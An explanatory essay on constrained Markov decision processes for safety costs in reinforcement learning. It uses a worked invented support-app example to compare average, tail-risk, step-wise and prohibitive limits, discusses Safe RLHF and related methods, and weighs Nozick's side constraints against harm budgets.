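# Constrained Markov decision processes for safety costs in reinforcement learning, and the harms that are hard to measure

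## What a constrained Markov decision process is

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions in which a system pursues a reward while keeping the expected total of a separate quantity, the cost, within a set limit. CMDPs are common in safe reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, doing more of what earned a high score. Safe reinforcement learning deals with the damage such a system may do during and after learning. The reward represents the task, and the cost represents the damage. For a delivery robot, the reward might be the number of parcels it delivers and the cost the number of times it hits something.

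Early work on the method dealt with harms that are easy to count, such as collisions. Researchers have also proposed it for support apps and chatbots, whose harms are emotional, psychological or ethical. The mathematics is the same for these harms, but much else is different.

### The model

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a numerical reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that where the process goes next depends only on the present state and action. A policy, written π, is the system's rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability to every available action in each state, so the choice may be random. Because of chance, the same policy can produce different courses of events with different total rewards. The expected total reward is the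 average over all these possible courses, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes it.

Most definitions include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third of its full value. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process has no end, and it is optional when there is a fixed last step.

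The constrained version adds a cost, which is a second number for each step, and a budget d for its expected total. With T steps and no discounting, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le d,$$

where r and c are the reward and the cost at step t, and the symbol E stands for the average over courses of events under the policy. There may be several costs, each with a budget of its own. The policies that respect every budget form the feasible set, and the solution is the member of that set with the highest expected reward. In the discounted version that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out, the same factor γ shrinks rewards and costs alike. A harm late in the process then uses up less of the budget than the same harm on the first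 day, which nobody would choose on ethical grounds and which comes in with the algebra.

One more symbol recurs throughout the field. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on cost that training raises while the policy exceeds the budget and lowers while it does not, in the combined objective

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

with J_r and J_c short for expected total reward and expected total cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, read λ as a price: if it is high at the optimum, the system is giving up a lot of reward to keep the cost down.

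### From queues to chatbots

Kushwaha and colleagues credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which papers such as *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) still cite for the definition. Parts of the theory are older; *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) described what optimal policies look like under several constraints. Typical problems of that period came from queues and communication networks, where an operator wants high throughput but has to keep delays under a bound. Linear programming solves such a problem exactly if there are few states and the transition probabilities are known.

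A robot whose joint angles vary continuously meets neither condition. Achiam and colleagues extended the framework to neural networks with an algorithm they describe as the first general-purpose one guaranteed to nearly meet the constraints at every update during training. They tested it on simulated robots learning to move around.

OpenAI's *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, the problem of keeping a system from doing harm while it is still trying things out. *Safety Gym* (OpenAI, 2019), which announced the paper's test environments, argues for this approach with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, the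 car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Under a constraint, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

Ray and colleagues say a fixed penalty is hard to choose because no one can compute before training which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. A penalty that is too small yields unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may prevent the system from learning anything. They also defend treating every policy within the budget as equally acceptable, so that if d is 1.5, a policy with an expected cost of 1.4 is as acceptable as one with 0.2. They argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. That seems true of many engineering tolerances but less true of distress, because each unit of cost below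 the budget is still distress that someone feels.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers rank pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness data, then maximised expected reward under a limit on expected cost. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the standard objective for constrained RLHF.

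Later work has varied what the budgets cover. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains a model that answers questions about images under two budgets, each with its own multiplier. One limits the average probability that the model gives real help with a harmful request, and the other limits the average probability that it refuses a harmless one. The second budget is needed because a model that refuses everything satisfies the first. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies budgets on how often an assistant may interrupt its user. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025) proposes a CMDP for behavioural-support apps whose cost represents emotional and ethical violations.

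The formula in Safe RLHF looks the same for chatbots as it does for robots, but its sum over time has only one term. The state is a prompt, the action is a whole answer, and the cost model scores that answer once. A budget of this kind limits average harm per answer across many prompts, but not the harm that accumulates in one person over weeks of use. This omission matters a great deal for dependence but hardly at all for instructions on making a weapon. A support app that decides day after day whether to disturb the same user is closer to Altman's original problem than a chatbot scored answer by answer.

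### A support app, solved by hand

An invented example of such an app is small enough to work out by hand. Each day the app either sends the user one prompt, such as an invitation to do a short exercise, or sends nothing. Over 30 days the user is calm on 24 and distressed on 6. A prompt produces 1 unit of engagement on a calm day and 1.5 on a distressed day, because distressed people in this example are more likely to tap on it. A prompt has a cost of 1 on a distressed day and 0 on a calm day. Sending nothing produces no engagement and has no cost. To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that prompts don't affect the user's mood on later days.

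Let p be the share of calm days on which the app prompts, and q the share of distressed days. Then

$$\text{expected reward} = 24 \cdot 1 \cdot p + 6 \cdot 1.5 \cdot q = 24p + 9q, \qquad \text{expected cost} = 6q.$$

Without a budget, the optimal policy is to prompt every day (p = q = 1), which gives a reward of 33 and a cost of 6. With a budget of 1.5, p stays at 1 because prompts on calm days add no cost. The constraint 6q ≤ 1.5 limits q to 0.25, so the reward falls to 24 + 2.25 = 26.25.

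| Prompts on distressed days (invented app, always prompting on calm days) | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the budget of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 24 | 0 | Yes |
| One in four | 26.25 | 1.5 | Yes, exactly |
| One in two | 28.5 | 3 | No |
| Always | 33 | 6 | No |

The best policy uses the whole budget whenever the harmful action raises the reward and the budget is tight enough to bind. If any budget remained, one more distressed-day prompt would raise the reward, so the policy would not be the best one. A designer who sets the budget at 1.5 should therefore expect the app to use all of it, rather than approach 1.5 only in a bad month.

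The policy also chooses at random whom to disturb. It prompts on each distressed day with probability one quarter, regardless of the user or the day. Over the month, about 18% of users receive no prompt on a distressed day and about 17% receive three or more, although the app's description of the two groups is the same. A non-random rule that treated every distressed day the same could only prompt always, which breaks the budget, or never, which forgoes 2.25 units of engagement. Randomising lets the policy use a budget that falls between the two.

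Random optimal policies also arise outside this invented example. Kushwaha and colleagues link them to having several constraints, but the app shows that one is enough. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a problem with K constraints requires randomising in at most K states. The app has one constraint and randomises only in the distressed state. The same paper shows that, with a single constraint, a policy that alternates between choices in a fixed order can do as well without randomising.

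An app could imitate that by prompting on every fourth distressed day and spreading the starting points evenly over its users. Half of them would then get one such prompt in the month and half would get two. The average is still 1.5 and the reward is still 26.25, but nobody gets three. I think most people would call this the fairer policy. The CMDP ranks the two policies equally because its formula uses only the averages.

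Each unit of cost on a distressed day brings in 1.5 units of reward, so the multiplier λ is 1.5 at the optimum. Raising the budget from 1.5 to 2.5, for example, raises the reward from 26.25 to 27.75. This rate holds until the budget reaches 6, after which more budget adds nothing. If a fixed penalty on each distressed-day prompt replaces the budget, the result depends on which side of 1.5 the penalty falls. At 1.4, each prompt is still worth 0.1, so the app sends all six. At 1.6, each prompt is a loss, so the app sends none. At exactly 1.5, every frequency scores the same, including the one in four that was optimal under the budget. No fixed penalty makes that frequency the only optimum, which is an extreme case of OpenAI's point about the collision fine.

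The same approach works for larger problems if the number of states is finite and the model is known. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a linear program whose unknowns are the frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state. In the app, these are 24p and 6q. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. Additional equations keep the frequencies consistent with the transition probabilities, so that a policy isn't credited with visiting a state more often than its actions lead there. The app example can omit those equations only because its prompts never change anyone's mood. If a prompt on a distressed day made distress more likely the next day, the cost of that prompt would include its effects on later days, and p and q would no longer be enough to calculate it.

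### What the designer has to supply

The solution took only three lines of algebra because the hard part, deciding that a prompt on a distressed day has a cost of 1, was done in the set-up. In Safety Gym's robot environments, a program can assign such a number by checking whether the robot touched something it should have avoided. For the app, the designer has to stipulate it. The number's absolute size does not matter, since doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the best policy unchanged, but its relative size matters once there is a second harm. If the app can also wake people at night, the designer has to either decide how many distressed-day prompts are as bad as one night of lost sleep or give lost sleep its own budget.

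People also choose the budget, and Ray and colleagues describe the threshold as a human choice. The formula gives no reason to choose a budget of 1.5 over 1 or 3. It does give the rate of exchange, 1.5 units of engagement for each unit of cost, and a company that earns its money from engagement will notice that rate.

The state has to contain whatever the harm depends on, a requirement that is easy to overlook in the example. The app's policy treats calm and distressed days differently, so the app has to know which is which. If it doesn't, it can only prompt with the same probability every day. The reward is then 33 times that probability and the cost is 6 times it, so the budget of 1.5 limits the probability to one quarter. The reward falls from 26.25 to 8.25. Knowing the user's mood therefore adds 18 to the reward, more than twice what the app can achieve without it. The safety constraint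 itself thus creates a strong commercial reason to monitor people's moods.

The user's mood that day may not be enough either. If the fifth prompt in a week annoys the user more than the first, the state needs a count of recent prompts. Without it, the Markov assumption fails and the cost is assigned to the wrong thing. *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy* (2025) uses a simulated health app that decides whether to send a message encouraging the user to walk. Its state includes the user's habituation to messages and the risk that they stop using the app. But those variables don't capture what a user might report in their own words, such as "I twisted my ankle." For someone who cannot walk, the simulation sets the reward to zero and raises both habituation and the risk of disengagement. The paper uses a language model to read such remarks and decide whether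 to send the message.

Ray and colleagues considered a similar objection, that a designer can get a cost function wrong just as easily as a reward function, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what we want. They answered that designers can learn costs from human judgements, as others had already learned rewards, and conjectured that separating things to do from things not to do would make a specification easier to learn and reuse. In their example, a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. This answer is reasonable for robots, where the rule carries over between tasks because bystanders would mostly agree on whether someone was struck. The invented app assigns a cost of 1 to prompting someone in distress, but two people reading the same messages might disagree about whether the user was distressed at all.

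## Choosing the form of the limit: an average, a worst case, every step or a ban

Even if everyone, including those two readers, agreed that a prompt to a distressed user has a cost of 1, the designer would still have to decide what the budget applies to. In the invented app it applies to an average, and very different months can produce the same average of 1.5. Imagine 100 users of a similar app. Ninety get no harmful prompts all month. The other ten are distressed every second day, and the app prompts them each time, so they get 15 harmful prompts each. That makes 150 prompts, or 1.5 per user, so the app is within its budget.

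An average budget limits extremes somewhat, as long as costs cannot be negative. If more than a tenth of the users had 15 harmful prompts each, the average would exceed 1.5. In general, under a budget of d, the share of users whose total is ℓ or more is at most d/ℓ (Markov's inequality), so the 100 users are the most that a budget of 1.5 allows to reach 15. To guarantee that no more than 1% of users reach 15 using the average alone, a designer would have to cut the budget to 0.15. Other forms of limit restrict the extremes directly.

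### Limits on the total

If C is one user's total cost over the period, the ordinary budget is E[C] ≤ d. Kim and Oh (2022) describe the weakness of this limit in *TRC*, a paper on robot navigation, using two policies whose total costs have the same mean but different spreads. If the robot fails once its cost passes some level, the policy with the wider spread fails more often, but a limit on the average allows both policies or neither.

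One remedy is to limit the probability that the total exceeds a chosen level ℓ:

$$P(C > \ell) \le \varepsilon.$$

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, treat this as a limit on the value at risk (VaR), a term from finance for the lowest level that the total exceeds with probability at most ε. For the 100 users and ε = 10%, the VaR is 0, because exactly ten of them have any cost. The app therefore passes a rule that no more than one user in ten may receive a harmful prompt. It would still pass if those ten received 30 each, because the rule limits how many users receive harmful prompts but not how many each user receives.

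Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the distance into account. It is the mean of the worst share ε of cases, and the limit is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min_{\eta}\left(\eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\bigr]\right) \le \ell.$$

For the 100 users, the mean of the worst tenth is 15, so the policy fails a CVaR limit of 1.5 even though it met the average budget. The mean depends on the share chosen, and for the worst fifth it is only 7.5 because that group includes ten people who came to no harm. The strictest limit on the total uses no share and requires P(C ≤ ℓ) = 1, so that no user exceeds ℓ.

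Tails are hard to estimate because few cases fall in them. With 100 simulated months and ε = 1%, an estimate of CVaR uses only one month. Tangri and Calliess find that both CVaR estimates and direct counts of violations become unstable as ε shrinks. Kim and Oh avoid sampling the tail by assuming that the total cost follows a normal distribution. Under that assumption, the mean of the worst tenth is about 1.75 standard deviations above the overall mean. The 100 users have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, so the formula gives 9.4 when the true figure is 15, and a designer who relied on it would underestimate the harm.

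Tangri and Calliess instead use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a given mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their limit amounts to

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}} \le \ell.$$

For the 100 users, the left side is 1.5 + 3 × 4.5 = 15, which is exact because the inequality is tight when most users are unharmed and the rest are equally harmed. For most other distributions, the left side overstates the tail, and the policy loses reward unnecessarily. In their tests in three simulated environments, only their method reliably stayed within the VaR limit during training.

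### Limits at every step, and bans

A step-wise limit applies to each day separately. It can restrict the day's average cost, E[c_t] ≤ ξ_t, or the cost itself, P(c_t ≤ ξ_t) = 1, where ξ_t is the threshold for day t. In the invented app, the cost is either 0 or 1, so the second version permits every prompt if the threshold is 1 or more and forbids all prompts on distressed days if it is lower. Such limits are more useful when the cost varies by degree, as with the speed of a car. They also don't limit the total cost across days. With a threshold of 1, the ten users with 15 harmful prompts each never had a day over the limit.

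A daily limit on the average stops the policy from using a whole month's budget in a user's worst week. If each of the 30 days is equally likely to be a distressed one, a threshold of 0.05 per day gives the same policy as a budget of 1.5 for the month. But if a user's six distressed days all fall in the week after a bereavement, the daily threshold lets the app prompt with a probability of only 5% on each of them. The expected number of harmful prompts is then 0.3, instead of the 1.5 that the monthly budget allows.

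A ban removes the action. If F(s) is the set of forbidden actions in state s, then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = 0 \quad \text{for every } a \in F(s).$$

A program called a shield can enforce a ban by checking each action before the system carries it out and blocking the forbidden ones. Banning prompts on distressed days reduces the invented app's reward by 2.25 units, and the ban's effectiveness depends on how accurately the app detects distress.

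Whether a limit of zero amounts to a ban depends on the form of the limit. The 100 users meet a VaR limit of zero at ε = 10%, although ten of them get 15 harmful prompts each. An average budget of zero does amount to a ban when costs cannot be negative, because the average is then zero only if nobody ever incurs a cost. A CMDP can therefore express a prohibition by setting d = 0, but deleting the action is simpler, and some of the standard theory stops applying when d = 0. For instance, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) derives its multiplier on the assumption that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget, which is impossible when costs are non-negative and the budget is zero.

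### Which limits imply which

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven forms of limit and prove how they relate. They call one form transformable into another if, for any limit of the first form, some limit of the second permits exactly the same policies. They call one form a conservative approximation of another if it is stricter, so that every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the other.

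The simplest conversion concerns limits on the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Charging a cost of 1 per visit turns such a limit into an ordinary budget. The main conversion turns a limit on a total into limits on single steps by keeping track of what is left of the budget. Without discounting, the remainder starts at η₁ = d and shrinks by each day's cost:

$$\eta_{t+1} = \eta_t - c_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \le d \;\Longleftrightarrow\; c_t \le \eta_t \text{ for every } t.$$

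In the invented app with a sure limit of 1.5 on the total, the first prompt on a distressed day leaves a remainder of 0.5. A second would add 1 to the total, so the step-wise rule blocks it. Wachi and colleagues use this method to turn a sure limit on the total into sure step-wise limits with changing thresholds, which include fixed thresholds as a special case. They convert the ordinary average budget in the same way, using the expected remainder as the threshold. The expected remainder depends on the policy, which limits the practical use of this conversion. A designer cannot write down thirty daily thresholds in advance and expect them to define the same problem.

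The policy needs to know the remainder, which isn't part of the app's state (calm or distressed). Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the accumulated cost to the state and penalise trajectories that exceed the limit. With an infinite penalty, the best policy never exceeds it. They prove that large enough finite penalties enforce a limit on the average cost or on the probability of exceeding a set cost. Their CVaR limit restricts the average excess over the level, which is 1.35 for the 100 users at a level of 1.5. The usual definition of CVaR gives 15, so readers should check which definition a paper uses.

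The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is difficult to limit directly. Wachi and colleagues show that a budget on the expected number of visits is a conservative approximation, because the probability of at least one visit can't be larger than the expected number of visits. The approximation is useful only for small budgets. If the app sends prompts on one distressed day in four, the expected number of harmful prompts is 1.5, which is useless as an upper limit because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The actual chance of at least one harmful prompt is 82%. If the designer instead sets the budget at 0.1 to keep the chance below 10%, and the app spreads its prompts evenly, the actual chance is 9.6%, so the approximation sacrifices hardly any reward.

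A limit can also be set on CVaR, which is not among the seven forms. Tangri and Calliess note that any policy whose CVaR is within ℓ also keeps its VaR within ℓ, though not the reverse, and that their Cantelli limit is stricter still. A CVaR limit also implies an average limit at the same level, because the mean of the worst cases is never below the overall mean. Average and VaR limits do not imply each other. The 100 users satisfy a VaR limit of 1 at ε = 10% but break an average limit of 1. If half the users got one harmful prompt and half got two, they would satisfy an average limit of 1.5 but break a VaR limit of 1.5 at ε = 10%, because half of them would exceed that level.

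The table gives the best policy for the invented app under each form of limit, assuming the app always prompts on calm days and can keep count of the harmful prompts it has sent.

| Limit (invented app) | Harmful prompts per user under the best policy | Expected reward | Mean of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at most 1.5 | One distressed day in four, at random | 26.25 | 3.4 |
| At most a 10% chance of exceeding 1.5 | One for 90% of users, six for 10% | 26.25 | 6 |
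| Mean of the worst tenth at most 1.5 | One for 95% of users, two for 5% | 25.58 | 1.5 |
| Never above 1.5 | One for everyone | 25.5 | 1 |
| Ban on distressed days | None | 24 | 0 |

The limit on the probability of exceeding the threshold gives the worst outcome for the most affected users. Once a user has exceeded the threshold, further prompts no longer count against the limit, so the best policy prompts a tenth of its users on every distressed day. Replacing the average limit with this one to protect the worst-off would therefore raise the mean of the worst tenth from 3.4 to 6. The CVaR limit avoids this but loses 0.67 units of reward.

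Wachi and colleagues observe that limits which must hold with certainty usually give more safety and less reward than limits on averages, and that the choice between them depends on the application. They also consider when the limit has to hold. Algorithms for limits on totals usually aim to satisfy them once training has settled, whereas algorithms for limits that must hold with certainty at every step typically try to satisfy them during training as well. The difference matters little for a simulated robot, whose collisions hurt no one, but an app that learns from live users can harm them while it trains.

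### Replacing the average for language models

An average limit is weaker in Safe RLHF than in the app, because the cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on human judgements can give a harmless answer a score below zero. Harmless answers can then offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers at −1 and one at +9 have an average of 0, which satisfies a budget of 0. Markov's inequality, which requires nonnegative scores, no longer applies, so a single answer can have any score if enough others score below zero.

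Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the average and ask how sure the developer can be of it. Their method, HC-RLHF, first sets some prompts aside. It trains a model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a margin to the measured average cost. It then runs the finished model on the m held-out prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on the average,

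$$U = \bar{z} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where z̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the measured costs and t comes from Student's distribution. If U is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method does not return a model whose true average cost is over the limit.

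The guarantee assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, that prompts after release resemble those in the test, and that the cost model's scores can be treated as the harm itself. Chittepu and colleagues state the first two assumptions and justify the first by the size of the sample. That justification is weak for rare, severe harms. A harm that occurs in one case in 2,000 has a 13.5% chance of not appearing in a test of 4,000 prompts, the size they used in one experiment. The measured spread then doesn't reflect that harm, and the bound can be too low more often than a δ of 10% allows. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that requires only bounded costs but gives a wider margin.

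They checked the theorem by running the method 30 times with δ = 0.1 and found no unsafe model. If the true failure rate had been 10%, the chance of finding none in 30 runs would have been about 4%, so the result is decent evidence, though the runs resampled the same data. In a second experiment, they tried five limits, once each. Safe RLHF met the three looser limits and missed the two strictest, while HC-RLHF met all five. When the method finds no solution, that outcome counts as safe under the theorem, but the developer may then go back to the base model, which the proof does not show to be safe.

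None of this protects the ten users with 15 harmful prompts each. In a sample of 10,000 users with the same proportions, U would be about 1.56, so the method would certify with high confidence that the average is below 1.6.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the average with a comparison of whole distributions. Their method, RAD, ranks the costs of a model's answers from lowest to highest and does the same for a reference model, usually the one from which training started. If Q(q) is the cost at position q in the ranking, with q running from 0 to 1, the limit is

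$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\bigl(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\bigr)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

The new model has to improve on the reference by at least κ in total, and the weights w determine which positions count most. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the top positions gives CVaR.

The formula adds up the improvements at the positions where the new model is better and ignores the positions where it is worse. Suppose all 100 users of a reference app get 3 harmful prompts, while in the new app 90 get none and 10 get 15. The improvement is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which satisfies a κ of 2 under equal weights, although the average has fallen by only 1.5 and the worst tenth has gone from 3 to 15. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth would reject the new app, since nothing improved there. But the same problem can occur within the tail, if most bad cases get better and the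 very worst get worse. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted risk falls by at least κ if the new model is nowhere worse than the reference. Where it is worse, the guaranteed fall shrinks by the weighted amount of the worsening. They also observed, but did not prove, that the worsening typically shrinks towards zero as training converges.

The experiments used a language model with 3 billion parameters and three random seeds. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, against 97% for RAD with CVaR weights, 92% with equal weights and 88% with VaR weights. As expected, the CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower tail. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, another language model judged the CVaR version's answer less harmful in 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and Safe RLHF's less harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the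 rest. That gap is smaller than the variation between seeds. A version whose weights rise exponentially towards the worst answers did better, at 28.0% against 19.9%. Tail weights probably help, but the choice of weights matters and the evidence so far is limited.

The tail in RAD is also made up of answers, while the tail in the 100-user example is made up of people. Over 30 days, the 100 users have 3,000 user-days, 150 of which include a harmful prompt with a cost of 1. The worst tenth of user-days has an average cost of 0.5, which looks mild, but the worst tenth of users has an average total cost of 15. To limit what happens to people, a developer has to add up each person's costs before looking at the tail.

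### Wrongs as quantities and wrongs as prohibitions

Every limit above zero permits some harm in exchange for reward. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives the classic account of why this may be the wrong way to think about wronging people. Nozick contrasted two views of rights. Under the first, which he called a utilitarianism of rights, a person should minimise violations, even by violating one right to prevent several other violations. Under the second, rights are side constraints that restrict what a person may do regardless of the total number of violations, so I may not wrong you even to stop two other people from being wronged.

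A CMDP's budget is a mathematical constraint, but unless it is zero, it is not a side constraint in Nozick's sense. Suppose the ten heavily prompted users were part of an experiment, and what the app learned from them spared the other ninety two harmful prompts each. The total would be 150 harmful prompts, instead of the 180 that the ninety would otherwise have received. A budget on the total favours the experiment, and a budget of 1.5 per user even requires something like it, because the average without it is 1.8. If prompting people in distress wrongs them, a side constraint rules the experiment out, because nobody asked the ten for their consent. Nozick's reason was that people lead separate lives, so the benefit to the ninety does not compensate the ten for the harm they suffered.

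The objection is that this seems to take harm less seriously. If a harmful prompt is bad, 180 are worse than 150, and the extra thirty also happen to people. Nozick asked whether it is irrational to refuse one violation when refusing leads to more, and he left open whether side constraints give way when the alternative is a catastrophe. A designer of support apps may not need to settle that. In the running example, most of what the app gains by using its harm budget is engagement, at 1.5 units per harmful prompt, and hardly any view that counts those prompts as wrongs would permit them for the sake of engagement.

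A single cost number also requires that harms can be added. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. A sign of this is that a small improvement to one option does not settle the choice. Someone may be unable to rank a month with more privacy against a month with better sleep, and may still be unable to after the second month gains one more good night. If the two months had been equally good, the extra night would have made the second one better. A single cost number rules out such cases.

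Giving lost sleep its own budget helps with part of the problem. Training will still produce a multiplier for each budget, but their ratio depends entirely on what users tap on, so it isn't an exchange rate between bad nights and harmful prompts. Suppose a message at night brings the invented app 0.5 units of engagement. If both budgets bind, the multipliers are 1.5 for harmful prompts and 0.5 for lost sleep, but this doesn't mean that one harmful prompt is as bad as three bad nights. The ratio would change if night messages became more popular, even though sleep would matter just as much.

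If no policy can satisfy both budgets, somebody has to decide which to relax and by how much. That again requires comparing incommensurable costs, and the CMDP doesn't specify how to do it. Bans have the same difficulty in a sharper form. A ban on prompting distressed users also blocks the message that offers a helpline to someone in danger. If the designer adds a rule that the app must always send that message, the two rules leave no permitted action when a distressed user is in danger.

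### Does every deployed system accept some risk?

Engineers can object to the side-constraint view because every deployed system has some chance of doing harm, and the only way to bring that chance to zero is to switch the system off. On this argument, a prohibition is a budget of allowable risk whose size has not been calculated.

The premise is true, but accepting a risk of error does not commit a designer to accepting the same amount of deliberate harm. Nozick faced the problem behind the premise in the same book. He asked how small the probability of a rights-violating harm has to be before imposing that risk no longer violates the right, and he found no clean answer in the natural rights tradition. Two versions of the invented app show why the conclusion does not follow. The first has a budget of 1.5, recognises distress perfectly and prompts on one distressed day in four. The second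 has a ban, but its detector misses one distressed day in four, and the app prompts on those days because it classifies the user as calm. Both have an expected cost of 1.5 and a reward of 26.25, so a CMDP cannot rank them. But the first prompts people it has classified as distressed because their taps earn reward, while the second prompts them by mistake. Someone who found out why they had been prompted would have a different complaint in each case.

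The reply is partly right when applied to the design of the detector. The designer of the second app releases it knowing that the detector misses a quarter of distressed days. A more sensitive detector would miss fewer but would also silence the app on some calm days, so setting its sensitivity trades engagement against harm, much as a budget does. A prohibition governs what the app may do once it has classified the day, so the designer needs a limit on errors alongside it.

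It also matters who bears the risk. People accept the dangers of traffic partly because nearly everyone benefits from traffic and also puts others at risk. The ten heavily prompted users bore all the harm, and anyone who knew how often they were distressed could have predicted this. Averages, VaR and CVaR are the same whether those ten are harmed at random or because of their illness. A designer who cares about the difference can give each recognisable group its own average budget. With a budget of 1.5 for people who are distressed every second day, the average in that group would have to fall from 15 harmful prompts to 1.5, whatever happened to everyone else.

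### Obligations in place of costs

Machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into machines, offers an alternative that needs no common scale. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, argues that putting ethics into numerical rewards commits a system to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong. Her agents infer obligations from facts. In her main example, a robot delivering parcels across a narrow bridge has a reason not to push someone off if they are standing on it, and a reason to rescue someone who has fallen into the water. Each reason is a default rule, which holds unless a rule with higher priority overrides it. A human or a program acting as moral judge corrects the robot case by case, and the robot adds a rule or changes the order of priority.

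Her architecture can enforce a prohibition, such as not pushing anyone, with a shield that blocks the action. It trains the robot separately to carry out a positive duty, such as rescue. For the support app, one rule could forbid prompts to distressed users, and a higher-priority rule could require the helpline message when someone is in danger. Ranking the rules would resolve the clash between the two bans without anyone having to decide how much distress a rescue is worth.

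Priorities don't by themselves produce side constraints. Dargasz considers a robot that has learned to rank rescue above not pushing, and so pushes one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning. She regards this as arguably sound reasoning. Nozick's view would normally forbid the push, and the architecture would implement either view, depending on what the judge taught. Ranking rules by priority also leaves little room for degree. If a rule applies when the user is distressed, an app that estimates a 30% chance of distress has to round that to yes or no before applying the rule. Dargasz lists the objection that her approach neglects consequences and their probabilities, and suggests expected outcomes as one possible basis for setting priorities. Her experiments were first tests in simulated bridge worlds, where the program has certain information about who is in the water.

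## Writing the cost function and setting the budget

Someone has to write the rule that turns events into costs, whichever form the limit takes. Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robot tasks, is an easy case because its harms can be counted.

### What Safety Gym counts

In each task, a robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box in a cluttered space. It can incur a cost in five ways: entering a marked circle on the floor, touching or moving a fragile vase, touching a fixed pillar, pressing the wrong button, or touching a moving object. By default, the cost is 1 at any step when one of these things happens and 0 otherwise. The simulator gives a separate cost for each kind of object as well as a combined one. For their experiments, Ray and colleagues used a combined cost of 1 at any step when one or more of these things happened. Hitting a vase and a pillar in the same step therefore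 adds 1 to the total, the same as hitting the vase alone. Because the cost is counted at every step, a robot that stays in one circle for 25 steps incurs the same total cost as one that enters 25 circles for one step each.

The budget was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, which allows an unsafe event in 2.5% of steps. The budget was the same for all 18 environments that had one, although half contained many more obstacles than the other half.

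Ray and colleagues scored each training run by the final policy's reward and cost per episode and by the average cost per step over all of training. A policy that ends over budget ranks below every policy that ends within it. Between two policies within the budget, one beats the other if it has a higher reward or a lower cost over training and is no worse on the other measure. Harm below the budget therefore affects the ranking, at least when it occurs during training, even though the paper treats all policies within the budget as equally acceptable. Training took 10 million steps for the simpler robots, so a run that stayed exactly at the target rate throughout would still include 250,000 unsafe steps.

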